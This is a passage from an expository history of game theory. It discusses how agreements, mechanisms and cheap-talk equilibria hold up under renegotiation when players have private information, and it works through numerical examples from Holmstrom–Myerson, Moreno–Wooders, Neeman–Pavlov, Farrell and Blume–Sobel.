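Comparing agreements across histories works in an infinitely repeated game because the players face the same game after every history. When players have private types, the game they face after exchanging messages depends on which messages they sent. A sensible test has to compare an agreement with what these players could do instead, given what they now know. The definitions do not specify how to make that comparison.

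### Before or after the players learn their types

Suppose the players have agreed on favourites and consider switching to always L. Ex ante, before either knows their own type, each expects 0.5 instead of 0.4, so both would switch. They would also keep to the new agreement, because a right type who expects the other to play L gets 0.2 by matching and nothing by going right alone. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, connects agreements made this early with the Coase theorem, the claim that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient result.

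But pedestrians usually know where they are going. At the interim stage, when each player knows only their own type, a right type would refuse to switch because it would cut their expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.2. A left type would refuse to switch to always R for the same reason. The game has two other equilibria without talk, in which one of the types randomizes, but each is worse than favourites for one type. So favourites survives at this stage, as long as the players can only switch to agreements without talk.

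Third, the players may renegotiate after exchanging messages. Under one possible agreement, each says which side they prefer, and they both play that side if they name the same one and randomize if they don't. When they randomize, each plays their own preferred side with probability 0.8, which makes the other indifferent between L and R. They then match less than a third of the time, and each has an expected payoff of only 0.16. The agreement as a whole gives both types an expected payoff of (0.8 + 0.16)/2 = 0.48. Telling the truth is still worthwhile, since a liar would get 0.42.

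At the interim stage, right types would not give up 0.48 for the 0.2 they would get from always playing L. But once the players have publicly disagreed, each expects 0.16, and playing L together would give them 0.8 and 0.2. Both would then gain from switching to L, the same alternative the right type refused before the messages. Public messages add to what each player knows. *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem* (1987) therefore studies procedures that meet a further condition on the information they convey while the players carry them out.

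Ex post, when both types are known, any mismatch is worse for both players than matching on either side. If the types differ, favourites is no longer even a Nash equilibrium, because a left type who knows that the other will play R does better by playing R too. Under always L, two right types would each get 0.2, when they could each get 0.8 by both switching to R.

All this assumes that the players learn each other's types before they act. If they learn them only when their actions collide, they have nothing left to renegotiate in a one-shot game. Parties to a contract may be better off, because they can sometimes change its terms after learning what they needed to know.

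### Whose gain counts

Comparing averages makes sense ex ante, when nobody knows which type they will be. At the interim stage, players know their own types, and a right type has no reason to accept a loss just because they would have gained as a left type. Requiring every type to gain makes sense only because neither player knows the other's type. It can still seem odd, since it rules out always L because a right type would lose, even when both players are left types and would welcome it.

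When Moreno and Wooders extended coalition-proofness to players with private types, they counted a group's deviation from an agreement as an improvement if no type of any member lost and at least one type of every member gained. They considered a weaker test that would require only one type of one member to gain, but the other members might then have no clear incentive to take part. They also considered requiring every type of every member to gain, but then a player could never join a deviation if one of their types received the same payoff whatever happened.

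The difference matters for always L. Suppose the players could instead talk first and play L only if they disagree or both prefer it. Left types would still get 0.8, while right types would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. Always L fails the test that Moreno and Wooders chose, because no type would lose from the change and both players would gain if they turned out to be right types. It passes the strictest test because left types already get the highest payoff in the game. With complete information, the choice between strict and weak Pareto dominance often matters only when there are ties. Here it determines whether two right types have to keep playing L even though left types would lose nothing by the change.

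### Which alternatives the players can switch to

Favourites survived at the interim stage only because none of the alternatives used talk. If the players can switch to the fair lottery, both types get 0.65 instead of 0.4, so favourites fails. It would be strange to forbid talk, because players have to talk to renegotiate at all. But then we have to decide how much talk to allow, and whether the players can use a mediator.

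Moreno and Wooders allow a mediator who collects reports of the players' types and privately recommends actions. This arrangement is a *communication equilibrium* if no single player would gain by lying to the mediator or disobeying. With two players, a communication equilibrium is coalition-proof if and only if no other communication equilibrium dominates it under Moreno and Wooders' test.

No mediator could improve on the fair lottery for both types. Half the time a player meets someone of the same type, and the most each can get is 0.8. Otherwise a left type meets a right type, and their payoffs add up to at most 1. On average, then, the left type's expected payoff plus the right type's can be no more than

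½(0.8 + 0.8) + ½(1) = 1.3.

The lottery and playing L after a disagreement both reach this total. Any change that helped one type would hurt the other.

In a different setting, *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2024) adds mediated mechanisms, which can create new private information between the parties, to a standard model of contract renegotiation. The only equilibrium outcome is then the *second-best* one, the best that the parties' incentives permit, whereas economists usually expect the threat of renegotiation to cause inefficiency in such models.

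A group with private types can also lie together. In a variant of three-player matching pennies from Moreno and Wooders, player 1's side of the coin is a private type rather than a choice. As before, players 1 and 2 win only if all three sides match. Suppose a mediator asks player 1 for the type, then recommends the reported side to player 2 and the opposite side to player 3. If players 2 and 3 follow the recommendations, players 1 and 2 always lose. But players 1 and 2 can agree that player 1 will lie and player 2 will do the opposite of the recommendation. If player 3 still follows the mediator, all three sides then match every time.

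Under the definition used by Moreno and Wooders, this joint lie defeats the agreement. Under Einy and Peleg's definition the agreement survives, because the players have already reported their types truthfully by the time they can plan a deviation. Moreno and Wooders reply that this assumes player 1 is short-sighted, since a player who expects to talk to player 2 later has an obvious reason to lie to the mediator first.

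The players also need to know whether an alternative would last. Talking and then fighting gives both types 0.48, which is better than the 0.4 from favourites, but the players would abandon the fight as soon as they disagreed. Whether this alternative should count against favourites makes no difference in this game, because the lottery is better than either. In general, though, the circular reasoning that disappeared from one-shot games with complete information can return, since an agreement may fail because of an alternative that would itself fail later.

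One way to resolve this is to work backwards through the stages, as Benoît and Krishna did for repeated games with a known end. Heller and Kuzmics start with agreements that survive renegotiation after the messages. The only important difference between these agreements in their game is how likely the players are to choose L when they disagree. Also allowing renegotiation at the interim stage removes none of them. Allowing it ex ante usually leaves just one, in which the players either always play L after a disagreement or always play R.

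As long as the players match, the average payoff in the two-type game is 0.65 whatever they do when they disagree, so the ex ante stage removes nothing. Suppose the left type feels more strongly, with u = 0.1 instead of 0.2.

| If they disagree, they play | Left type expects | Right type expects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| L or R by fair lottery | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.675 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

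Before the players learn their types, they would all choose L. Once they know their types, left types and right types disagree about every change from one row to another. Whether the fair lottery is renegotiation-proof therefore depends on whether the players could talk before learning their types.

### What a vote gives away

The comparisons so far leave out what players learn from each other's willingness to switch. Suppose they have agreed on favourites and now vote secretly on switching to always L. They learn only the result, and switch if both vote yes. Left types vote yes and right types vote no.

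If the proposal passes, both players know they are left types. They play L and get 0.8 each, as they would have under favourites, so they gain nothing by switching.

If the proposal fails, they can't go back to favourites. A left type who voted yes knows that the other is a right type, who would play R under favourites, so the left type should also play R. If they both play R after any failed vote, they match every time, and left types expect 0.5 and right types 0.8. Both types still want to vote as they did. The proposal was to play L always, but the vote leads them to play R whenever they disagree.

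A proposal that every type would accept avoids this problem. Both types prefer the fair lottery to favourites, so a yes vote reveals nothing about the voter's type, and the players can keep using the odds they started with. This is a good reason to require every type to gain at the interim stage. But the requirement misses some changes that only certain types would accept, and these may be the ones that cause an agreement to unravel. Holmstrom and Myerson gave an example in which everyone may reject a rule that is efficient given people's incentives to lie, and they called rules that resist such rejection *durable*.

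The table shows whether each agreement in the original two-type game passes or fails under each of these choices. An agreement fails ex ante if an alternative has a higher average payoff. It fails at the interim stage if an alternative is strictly better for both types. In the last column, it fails if both players would strictly gain from switching once they know each other's types.

| Agreement | Ex ante, alternatives without talk | Interim, alternatives without talk | Interim, alternatives with talk | Types known |
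|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails if the types differ |
| Always L | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails if both are right types |
| Talk, then fight | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails if the types differ |
| Talk, then fair lottery | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### Why repeated games with known payoffs are easier

In a repeated game with complete information, most of these choices hardly arise. Farrell and Maskin suppose that the players negotiate before the game and again after each round, so the structure of the game determines when they can renegotiate. Each player has only one type, so an average gain is the same as a gain for every type. Agreeing to a change also reveals no private information. When a firm offers to end a price war, its rival already knows that the firm would earn more from peace.

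The remaining question is which alternatives count, and the dispute over SRP, consistent sets and Pearce's definition was mostly about this. The question is hard, but everyone in that dispute could at least agree on what each player would gain or lose from a given change.

Even with known payoffs, timing can become ambiguous if players can talk mid-round, after one of them has privately received a recommendation, as in the game of Chicken, or privately picked an action at random. Farrell and Maskin avoid this problem by placing negotiations between rounds and assuming that players can then see how the others randomized.

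## 1983–2013: durable rules, informed coalitions and renegotiated contracts

Bengt Holmstrom and Roger Myerson circulated their paper on durable rules in September 1981, about two years before Farrell's first notes on renegotiation in repeated games. They approached these questions by studying a group whose members each have private information and who need a rule for turning that information into a decision. Their theory involves no history or threats.

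A *decision rule* picks a decision, possibly by lottery, based on the types that people report. It is *incentive compatible* if nobody, whatever their type, expects to gain by lying when everyone else tells the truth. The *revelation principle* lets theorists consider only incentive-compatible rules. People can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of a more complicated procedure by reporting their types to someone who then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. They would have no reason to lie, because each person's strategy was already a best response to the others'.

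An incentive-compatible rule is *interim incentive efficient* if no other incentive-compatible rule raises the expected payoff of some type of some person without lowering that of any type of anyone else or of the same person. This applies weak Pareto dominance to types instead of people. A group may still have reason to replace such a rule, because although any change that helps one type hurts another, the type it hurts may be one that nobody in the group has.

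### A rule that everyone may vote to drop

Holmstrom and Myerson showed that people may unanimously reject an efficient rule. For example, suppose two partners have to choose plan A, B or C. Partner 1 is equally likely to be type 1a or 1b, and partner 2 is equally likely to be type 2a or 2b, whatever the other's type. The table shows what each plan is worth to each type.

| Plan | 1a | 1b | 2a | 2b |
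|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

Their rule is to choose B if partner 2 reports 2b. If partner 2 reports 2a, they choose A when partner 1 reports 1a and C when partner 1 reports 1b.

The rule is incentive compatible, but type 2a is indifferent between telling the truth and lying. Telling the truth gives 2a A half the time and C half the time, for an average of 1, and claiming to be 2b also gives 1. Every other type strictly prefers to tell the truth. With types 1a and 2b, both partners would do better under A than B, but the rule chooses B because choosing A would let type 2a get 1.5 by lying. The rule has the highest expected total of any incentive-compatible rule, 5. It is therefore interim incentive efficient, since any rule that was better for one type and worse for none would have a higher total.

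Now suppose that someone proposes always choosing A, and the partners vote before reporting their types.

| Rule | 1a expects | 1b expects | 2a expects | 2b expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Type 1b votes no. Type 1a and both types of partner 2 vote yes, because A is the best plan any of them could get. The partners therefore drop the efficient rule whenever partner 1 is type 1a.

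The vote matters even when the proposal fails. If partner 2 voted yes and the proposal lost, partner 1 must be type 1b. Type 2a was willing to tell the truth only while partner 1 might have been type 1a. Type 2a now knows that the truth would lead to C, which gives 2a nothing, and so claims to be 2b and gets B. The old rule is formally still in force, but it now always leads to B, and type 1b gets 4 instead of 6.5.

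Holmstrom and Myerson called a rule *durable* if the players, whatever their types, would never vote unanimously to replace it with any alternative proposed by a neutral third party (as summarized in Evans and Reiche, 2013, *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*). Everyone votes at once, and a single no keeps the existing rule. There is therefore always a trivial equilibrium in which everyone votes no because they expect the others to, and their own vote would change nothing. The definition disregards this equilibrium, since otherwise every incentive-compatible rule would be durable. Holmstrom and Myerson proved that some rules are both efficient and durable.

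A durable rule can also be inefficient. Suppose two partners each have two equally likely types. Option A is worth 2 to each partner, while option B is worth 3 to each if their types match and nothing if they don't. Always choosing A is durable and gives them 2 each. They could average 2.5 each by reporting their types and choosing B only if the reports match, and neither would have a reason to lie.

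Always choosing A is still durable. If each partner expects the other to report at random under the new rule, the reports carry no information. The partners would then choose B half the time, and B would be worth only 1.5 on average, so each would expect 1.75, less than A gives, and vote no. Every alternative rule has a babbling equilibrium like this one, as in cheap talk, where reports carry no information about types. Without that information, no decision is better than A.

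For this reason, Neeman and Pavlov (2010) call durability arguably too weak in *Renegotiation-proof Mechanism Design*. A rule counts as durable if the vote has at least one nontrivial equilibrium that keeps it, even if all the voters would prefer another equilibrium. The criticism is persuasive in this example, where the partners want exactly the same thing. If they can discuss replacing the rule, they can surely also agree to tell the truth under the new one.

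### Who makes the proposal

Evans and Reiche object instead that real agreements rarely come with a neutral outsider who suggests replacements. When one of the parties makes the suggestion, the others can learn from it. If partner 1 proposed always choosing A, partner 2 would know before any vote that partner 1 was type 1a.

The result can depend on who proposes the new contract. Neeman and Pavlov describe a model by Paul Beaudry and Michel Poitevin in which only one of two parties has private information, and either may propose a new contract after they have played the first. If each party's payoff depends only on their own type, proposals from the uninformed party lead to efficient outcomes, but proposals from the informed party may not.

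Nishimura (2021), in *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who each know something about the value of a good, with the seller choosing the trading procedure. There can be a continuum of equilibria, because the buyer can interpret an unexpected proposal in many ways. Under a standard refinement, the *intuitive criterion*, the buyer cannot attribute a proposal to types of seller who would lose by making it however the buyer reacted. Nishimura proved that only the equilibrium payoffs that are worst for the seller survive this refinement. Two concepts that Myerson introduced in 1983, the *core mechanism* and the *neutral optimum*, instead select procedures that no other feasible procedure improves on for the seller's types.

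Both approaches involve an imagined speech by the seller. Under the intuitive criterion, the seller says "only a seller like me would gain by proposing this". Under Myerson's concepts, the seller argues for a procedure that would benefit a seller of any type. Nishimura doesn't try to settle which speech a buyer should find more convincing.

Several economists revised durability. Crawford reformulated it in a study of how private information interacts with when people commit themselves. Peter Cramton and Thomas Palfrey proposed *ratifiability*, and Roger Lagunoff proposed *resilience*. According to Neeman and Pavlov, none of the concepts in this literature is fully satisfactory, because each is either guaranteed to have a solution only in some environments or, like durability, too weak.

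### Coalitions that pool what they know

Breaking an agreement is also harder for a group whose members have private types, because they may need to combine what they know and one of them may want to mislead the others.

Moreno and Wooders handle this by giving the group its own mediator. Each member reports a type to the new mediator, who decides which types the group will report to the original one. The new mediator then sees all the original mediator's recommendations to the group and tells each member what to do instead. The original arrangement is a *coalition-proof communication equilibrium* if no group has a self-enforcing plan of this kind that benefits its members without making any of their types worse off.

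Members can therefore pool everything they know, but the group's plan fails if any member would gain by lying to the new mediator or disobeying it. In the matching-pennies game with a private type, player 1 is willing to tell player 2 the truth because they win together. If player 1 instead won when player 2's side failed to match, player 1 would lie to the new mediator, and the two could not rely on a plan that used player 1's report.

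Einy and Peleg let a coalition change only its members' actions, and they also let it use all its members' types and recommendations. But they count a change as an improvement only if it benefits every member after every possible combination of type and recommendation.

This strict standard makes it harder for a group to overturn an agreement, but also harder for its members to betray one another afterwards. Moreno and Wooders illustrate the second effect with a game in which three players each choose left, centre, right or defect. If all choose left, player 1 gets 2 and the others get nothing. Likewise, only player 2 gets 2 if all choose centre, and only player 3 does if all choose right. The players have agreed on a combination that gives everyone 0, but they consider replacing it with a lottery over these three outcomes, which would give each an average of 2/3.

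When the lottery picks centre, players 1 and 3 are due to get nothing. If they both defect, they get 1 each and leave player 2 with −2. Moreno and Wooders therefore don't regard the lottery as self-enforcing, and the original agreement survives. Under Einy and Peleg's definition, this defection doesn't count because player 1 would not gain from it when told to choose left, which already gives player 1 the maximum of 2. The lottery is then self-enforcing, so the original agreement fails. Moreno and Wooders seem to be right about this game, since players 1 and 3 know when they have been told to choose centre and can choose to defect only in that case.

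Their definition also has a gap. With two players, any interim efficient rule would satisfy it, including the partners' original rule, which they vote to drop whenever partner 1 is type 1a. The switch to A does not count against that rule because type 1b would lose from it, even though type 1b could refuse.

### Changing the outcome afterwards

So far the players have reconsidered a rule before using it, but they may also reconsider its result. A *mechanism* is the set of rules that specifies which messages people can send and what outcome follows. *Interim renegotiation* replaces the mechanism before people play it, while *ex post renegotiation* replaces the outcome afterward.

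Most economists who study renegotiation assume that whoever designs the mechanism knows how the parties will renegotiate and can allow for it. Neeman and Pavlov, who published the final version of their paper in 2013, assume that the designer doesn't know, and look for mechanisms that would survive any plausible procedure. In their model, people choose an alternative and pay each other money. An equilibrium of a mechanism is *ex post renegotiation-proof* if it meets two conditions:

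- Once the mechanism has produced an outcome, the parties would not agree to replace it. With known payoffs, this means that no feasible outcome weakly Pareto-dominates it.
- Nobody can gain by departing from their strategy and then renegotiating whatever outcome results.

The second condition excludes many mechanisms that always produce efficient outcomes. Suppose a seller values a good at 1, and a buyer values it at either 0 or 2. If the mechanism lets the buyer purchase the good at any fixed price between 0 and 2, the buyer does so exactly when trade is efficient.

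If the price is 1.5, a buyer who values the good at 2 can decline it and then offer 1.2. The seller gains 0.2 by accepting, and the buyer saves 0.3. If the price is 0.5, a buyer with no use for the good can take it and sell it back for 0.8, making 0.3. Only a price of exactly 1 prevents both, because the buyer then pays what the good is worth to the seller and gains nothing by haggling or reselling.

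A mechanism that charges people in this way for the effect of their reports on everyone else is called a *Groves mechanism*. The payments must also balance, because otherwise the parties could share any money left over. Neeman and Pavlov found that in some settings only these mechanisms, or versions in which the charge is right only on average, survive renegotiation, while in others any efficient rule does.

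| What people know | Efficient rules that survive ex post renegotiation |
|---|---|
| Two people know everything, and any combination of their types can occur | Those with balanced Groves payments |
| Three or more people know everything | All |
| Types are private and independent, payoffs depend only on one's own type, and types come out during renegotiation | Those with balanced payments that match Groves payments on average |
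| Three or more people have suitably correlated types | All |

A third person helps because the other two can report the situation and each pay that person a large fine if their reports differ. Renegotiation won't cancel the fine, since the third person wants to keep it. With only two people, a punishment that hurts both wastes something, so they would agree to undo it. If types are private but correlated, people can still check reports against each other statistically.

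There may be no mechanism that works for two people. Suppose the seller's value can also vary, between 1 and 3, and that both people know both values. Trade is efficient only when the buyer's value is 2 and the seller's is 1. To prevent the buyer from misleading the mechanism, the buyer should pay 1 extra when they trade, which is the value the seller gives up. To prevent the seller from misleading it, the seller should receive 2 extra, which is the value the buyer gains. A single payment from the buyer to the seller cannot equal both amounts.

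If the values are private, each party reports its value without knowing the other's, so the payments need to be right only on average. Suitable mechanisms then exist, but in any of them the expected payoffs of a seller who values the good at 3 and a buyer who values it at 0 add up to −1/4. At least one of them would rather stay out, so no suitable mechanism would get every type to take part voluntarily.

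All these outcomes are efficient, but outcomes may be inefficient if one person's private information affects another's payoff. Suppose an item is worth 0 to the buyer and 1 to the seller in a bad state, and 2 to the buyer and 1.5 to the seller in a good state. The states are equally likely, and only the seller knows which has occurred. A mechanism that never allows trade is ex post renegotiation-proof, even though trade would benefit both in the good state. The seller would then need a price of at least 1.5, but would also accept that price in the bad state, so the buyer would expect the item to be worth only 1 and would refuse.

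Neeman and Pavlov point out that people might learn more while renegotiating than they would from a simple vote on a new outcome. They therefore also consider a deliberately severe test, in which an "oracle" tells everyone the truth before they renegotiate. The no-trade mechanism fails this test because both parties would trade once they knew the state was good. No other mechanism passes either, since the seller is always more eager to sell in the bad state.

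A mechanism that survives ex post renegotiation may still fail before anyone plays it. Interim efficiency is necessary to prevent this but not sufficient, as the partners' example showed. Neeman and Pavlov found no complete characterization of what survives at both stages. They showed that efficient outcomes with balanced Groves payments are enough when types are independent and each person's payoff depends only on their own type. Unlike the partners' rule, such a mechanism makes telling the truth each person's best strategy whatever the others do, so nothing they learn while discussing a replacement can make them start lying.

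Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava had earlier reached a more positive conclusion about the interim stage. In settings with money and private values, they found a way to make every interim efficient rule withstand both communication and renegotiation before play. But their method uses inefficient punishments, which the parties could agree to undo afterwards.

### Renegotiation as a move in the game

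Requiring a mechanism to survive every renegotiation procedure eliminates many mechanisms. Evans and Reiche allow only one procedure. In their example, a company's headquarters sets a price list for all its shops. After a customer places an order, the salesperson may offer a larger quantity at a discount, and the customer can accept it or keep the original order.

If the order revealed how much the customer valued the product, the salesperson could propose the efficient quantity at a price that took all the remaining gain. Customers would therefore order as if they valued it less. Headquarters may not want the sale that is most profitable for the shop, perhaps because a customer who buys more today will buy more from other divisions later.

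Evans and Reiche worked out which quantities a price list can achieve despite this. Customers who value the product more must get more of it. Those who value it most must get the efficient quantity, and nobody may get more than is efficient. Every customer must get at least as much as they would if the salesperson had set the prices alone. The quantity must also not rise too steeply from one customer type to the next, with a limit that depends on how common the types are. These conditions are also sufficient when quantities increase smoothly and strictly.

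The headquarters can use the same price list that would work if renegotiation were impossible. In equilibrium, customers randomize among orders meant for people who value the product less than they do. The salesperson can therefore infer from an order only that the customer values the product at least as much as the intended buyer does. The salesperson can do no better than offer the original price list again, and the customer then chooses the quantity the headquarters intended. Evans and Reiche proved that every equilibrium leads to this result. Most customers can end up with less than the efficient quantity, which would fail Neeman and Pavlov's test.

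The result assumes that the salesperson's second offer is final. Gretschko and Wambach (2017), in *Contract (Re-)Negotiation with Private and Common Values*, note that any fixed limit on the number of offers lets the person making them commit to the last one. A seller allowed ten offers could skip the first nine and make the best one last, when nobody can reopen it. Gretschko and Wambach therefore let an uninformed party, the *principal*, make any number of new offers to an *agent* who has one of two types.

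Whether a contract survives now depends on what the principal believes about the agent, so Gretschko and Wambach classify pairs of contracts and beliefs. They call a set of these pairs renegotiation-proof if it meets two conditions. The principal must never strictly gain by moving from one pair in the set to another, and one more round of offers must always be able to lead from a pair outside the set to one inside it. Asheim used similar conditions for repeated games. Gretschko and Wambach's conditions correspond to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a game with unlimited offers, meaning that everyone acts optimally at each point given their beliefs.

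If the agent's type doesn't directly affect the principal's payoff, only efficient contracts that separate the two types survive renegotiation. The principal can offer to replace any inefficient contract with a single new one that is better for the principal and for both types of agent. Both types can accept it, so accepting reveals nothing about the agent's type.

In insurance, by contrast, inefficient contracts can survive unlimited renegotiation, including some that high-risk and low-risk customers share. Low-risk customers are cheaper to insure but also value cover less, and there may be no single new contract that the insurer and both types prefer. The insurer would then have to offer different contracts to different types, and might end up worse off once customers' choices revealed their risk.

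## 1993–2026: advice games and communication-proof equilibrium

Advice binds nobody, unlike an insurance contract, which binds the insurer until both sides agree to change it. An adviser can always say more, and the listener can always ask for more. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982, a *sender* privately learns their type and sends a message to a *receiver*, who knows only the probability of each type. The receiver then chooses an action. Payoffs depend on the type and the action but not on the message. Sally's job application, described earlier, is a game of this kind.

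Although only one player has private information and only the other acts, it isn't easy to say which equilibria would survive more talk, as the following game shows. The two types are equally likely, and each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Type 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

The receiver would choose a1 if sure of type 1 and a2 if sure of type 2. With no information about the type, the receiver chooses a3, which is worth 2, over a1 and a2, which are each worth 1.5 on average.

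Every equilibrium leads to a3. Suppose some message gave the sender a chance of a1. Type 1 would always send such a message, so any other message would reveal type 2 and lead to a2, which gives type 2 nothing. Type 2 would therefore copy type 1, and the receiver, unable to tell them apart, would choose a3. No message can lead to a2 either, since both types prefer a3 and could get it by sending another message.

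### Farrell's test

Type 1 would like to deviate from this equilibrium by saying "I am type 1". If the receiver believed it and chose a1, type 1 would get 2 instead of 1. Type 2 would not want to say the same thing, because a1 would give it 1 instead of 2. The receiver therefore seems to have good reason to believe the announcement.

The usual ways of narrowing down equilibria don't capture this argument. They restrict what a receiver can infer from an unexpected message, as the intuitive criterion does for a seller's proposal. But when messages don't directly affect payoffs, players can babble using every message, so no message is unexpected. Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel point out in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* that the standard refinements therefore have no power in these games.

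Joseph Farrell's solution, in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), was to assume that the players already share a language such as English. The receiver then understands what an unexpected message means and only has to decide whether to believe it. Farrell called such a message a *neologism*. Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, give a formal definition. Let S be a set of types, and let B(S) be the receiver's best action after learning that the type is in S and nothing more. The neologism "my type is in S" is *credible* if

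- every type in S strictly prefers B(S) to the action it gets in equilibrium, and
- no type outside S does.

An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if the sender has no credible neologism. In the two-type game, "I am type 1" is credible against every equilibrium, so none is neologism-proof.

The same thing happens in the most widely used model of advice, Crawford and Sobel's quadratic example. The type is now a number θ, called the *state*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action a to match the state, so its payoff is −(θ − a)². The sender wants the action to be higher than the state by a fixed *bias* b, so its payoff is −(θ + b − a)². In every equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the state, and the receiver chooses the middle of that interval.

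With a bias of 1/8, the game has only two equilibrium outcomes. In one, the sender babbles and the receiver chooses 0.5. In the other, the sender reveals whether the state is above 0.25, and the receiver chooses 0.125 or 0.625. When the state is exactly 0.25, the sender's ideal action is 0.375, which is halfway between 0.125 and 0.625, so the sender is indifferent between them.

Senders with high states can upset both equilibria. Against babbling, where the receiver chooses 0.5, the sender can say "the state is above one half", and a receiver who believes this chooses 0.75. A sender at 0.5 wants 0.625, halfway between those two choices, so the announcement helps senders above one half and would hurt those below. Against the informative equilibrium, "the state is above 7/12" works the same way. Blume (1996) notes in *Information Transmission and Preference Similarity* that Farrell already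 knew the test tends to reject every equilibrium of this model.

### What silence reveals

If type 1 can always make a believable announcement, a sender who doesn't make it must be type 2. In the two-type game, the receiver should then respond to silence with a2, which gives type 2 a payoff of 0. Type 2 therefore also wants to say "I am type 1", to get a payoff of 1. Once both types say it, the announcement carries no information, and the receiver returns to a3.

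Farrell's test compares what type 2 would get from the announcement with what it would get if the receiver kept choosing a3. But the receiver would have no reason to keep choosing a3 once type 1 had started making the announcement. The vote on replacing "favourites" with "always L" raised the same problem, because left types could infer from a failed vote that they were facing a right type. Game theorists call this kind of objection the Stiglitz critique, after the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

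Despite the critique, Farrell's test still has some use as a description of behaviour. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap‐talk games*, found that laboratory subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. The credibility of the neologism predicted how senders departed from an equilibrium, and receivers' choices showed that they understood why. So people notice when an announcement would be believable, but whether an equilibrium can last depends on what they would do after the announcement had become routine.

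In *Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Steven Matthews, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite kept Farrell's approach but let the sender explain what each type would say, as well as name a set of types. They proposed three nested tests: strong, ordinary and weak announcement-proofness.

### Replacements that would themselves last

Andreas Blume and Joel Sobel answered the critique by limiting what can upset an equilibrium. *Communication-proof equilibria in cheap-talk games* (1995) supposes that the players get a new chance to talk after the sender's first message. The receiver has by then revised his beliefs about the sender's private information, so the players face a new sender-receiver game. They might switch to an equilibrium of that game if they prefer it to what they were about to do. An announcement that would stop being credible once everyone expected it is not part of any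 equilibrium of the new game, so it cannot upset the original one.

Being an equilibrium isn't enough, because the players might abandon the replacement too. Blume and Sobel therefore divide equilibria into good and bad, so that

- no good equilibrium can upset another good one, and
- for every bad equilibrium, there is a good one that can upset it.

An equilibrium of the original game is *communication-proof* if it is good in a division of this kind.

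John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the same two conditions in the 1940s to define a *stable set* of outcomes, and Asheim's theory of repeated games, described earlier, uses them too. Since the definition of "good" refers to other good equilibria, a suitable division into good and bad might not exist. Suppose there are only three options, where P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. If P is good, Q must be bad. Only Q beats R, so R must be good. But R beats P, and no good option can beat another. Starting from Q or R leads to the same contradiction, and the three can't all be bad, because every bad option must be beaten by a good one.

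Blume and Sobel proved that communication-proof equilibria nevertheless exist in their games. They also proved that in a class of games where the players have common interests, every communication-proof outcome is efficient.

In the two-type game a3 survives. If the sender's first message reveals nothing, a further round of talk repeats the same game, whose equilibria all lead to a3. Type 1 would still like to announce itself, but in any equilibrium where it does, type 2 copies it. If type 2 got 3 from a2 instead of 0, both types could tell the truth and get their favourite actions, and the receiver would get 3 instead of 2. Truth-telling would then be a good equilibrium, because nobody could do better, and a3 would be bad.

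A game from Baliga and Sjöström shows why it matters whether a replacement would last. The three types are equally likely, and each row is one of the receiver's actions.

| | Type a | Type b | Type c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| B | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 3, −3 |
| C | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| D | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | −1, −1 |

This game has two equilibrium outcomes. In the *uninformative* one, the sender reveals nothing and the receiver chooses C. In the *partly informative* one, types a and b say "I am a or b" and the receiver chooses D, while type c says "I am c" and the receiver chooses C. Compared with the uninformative equilibrium, the partly informative one is better for types a and b, gives type c the same payoff, and raises the receiver's average payoff from 3 to 3.67.

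Farrell's test selects the partly informative equilibrium and rejects the uninformative one because "I am a or b" is a credible neologism. But a receiver who hears "I am a or b" would naturally ask which one. Both types are happy to answer, since they would get 4 instead of 2, and the receiver would get 5 instead of 4. If type c expects this question, however, c will also claim to be a or b, and then claim to be a, to get 3 instead of 1, so the partly informative equilibrium only works if the receiver never asks.

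It is therefore bad under Blume and Sobel's criterion, because the truthful conversation between the receiver and types a and b would replace it. The uninformative equilibrium is good, since the only equilibrium that could upset it is bad. The receiver would benefit from promising to listen to only one message but cannot make that promise binding.

Baliga and Sjöström reach the same conclusion using their own concept, in which only the receiver can prolong the conversation. They compare it to coalition-proofness, with types in place of players. A set of types can object to an equilibrium only if no smaller set within it could credibly object to that objection.

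### Why only equilibria should count

According to Blume, Farrell had discussed requiring a neologism to be part of an equilibrium. The requirement is plausible if players treat a new way of talking as a precedent. If the new usage isn't part of an equilibrium, someone has a reason to deviate once the others understand it, so it can't coordinate expectations for long.

But the answer also depends on whose gain can justify a switch. In the quadratic model, some types of sender prefer babbling to a more informative equilibrium. With a bias of 1/8, a sender whose state is 0.3 wants an action of 0.425, so she prefers the babbling action, 0.5, to either action in the informative equilibrium, 0.125 or 0.625. Babbling therefore survives if a change needs the consent of every type. Frug and Gavan observe that every equilibrium of the model survives this test, because each is the favourite of some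 types. If the players could choose before the sender learned the state, they would agree on the most informative equilibrium. Chen, Kartik and Sobel don't consider this a compelling reason to select it, since different types of sender disagree about the equilibria once they know the state.

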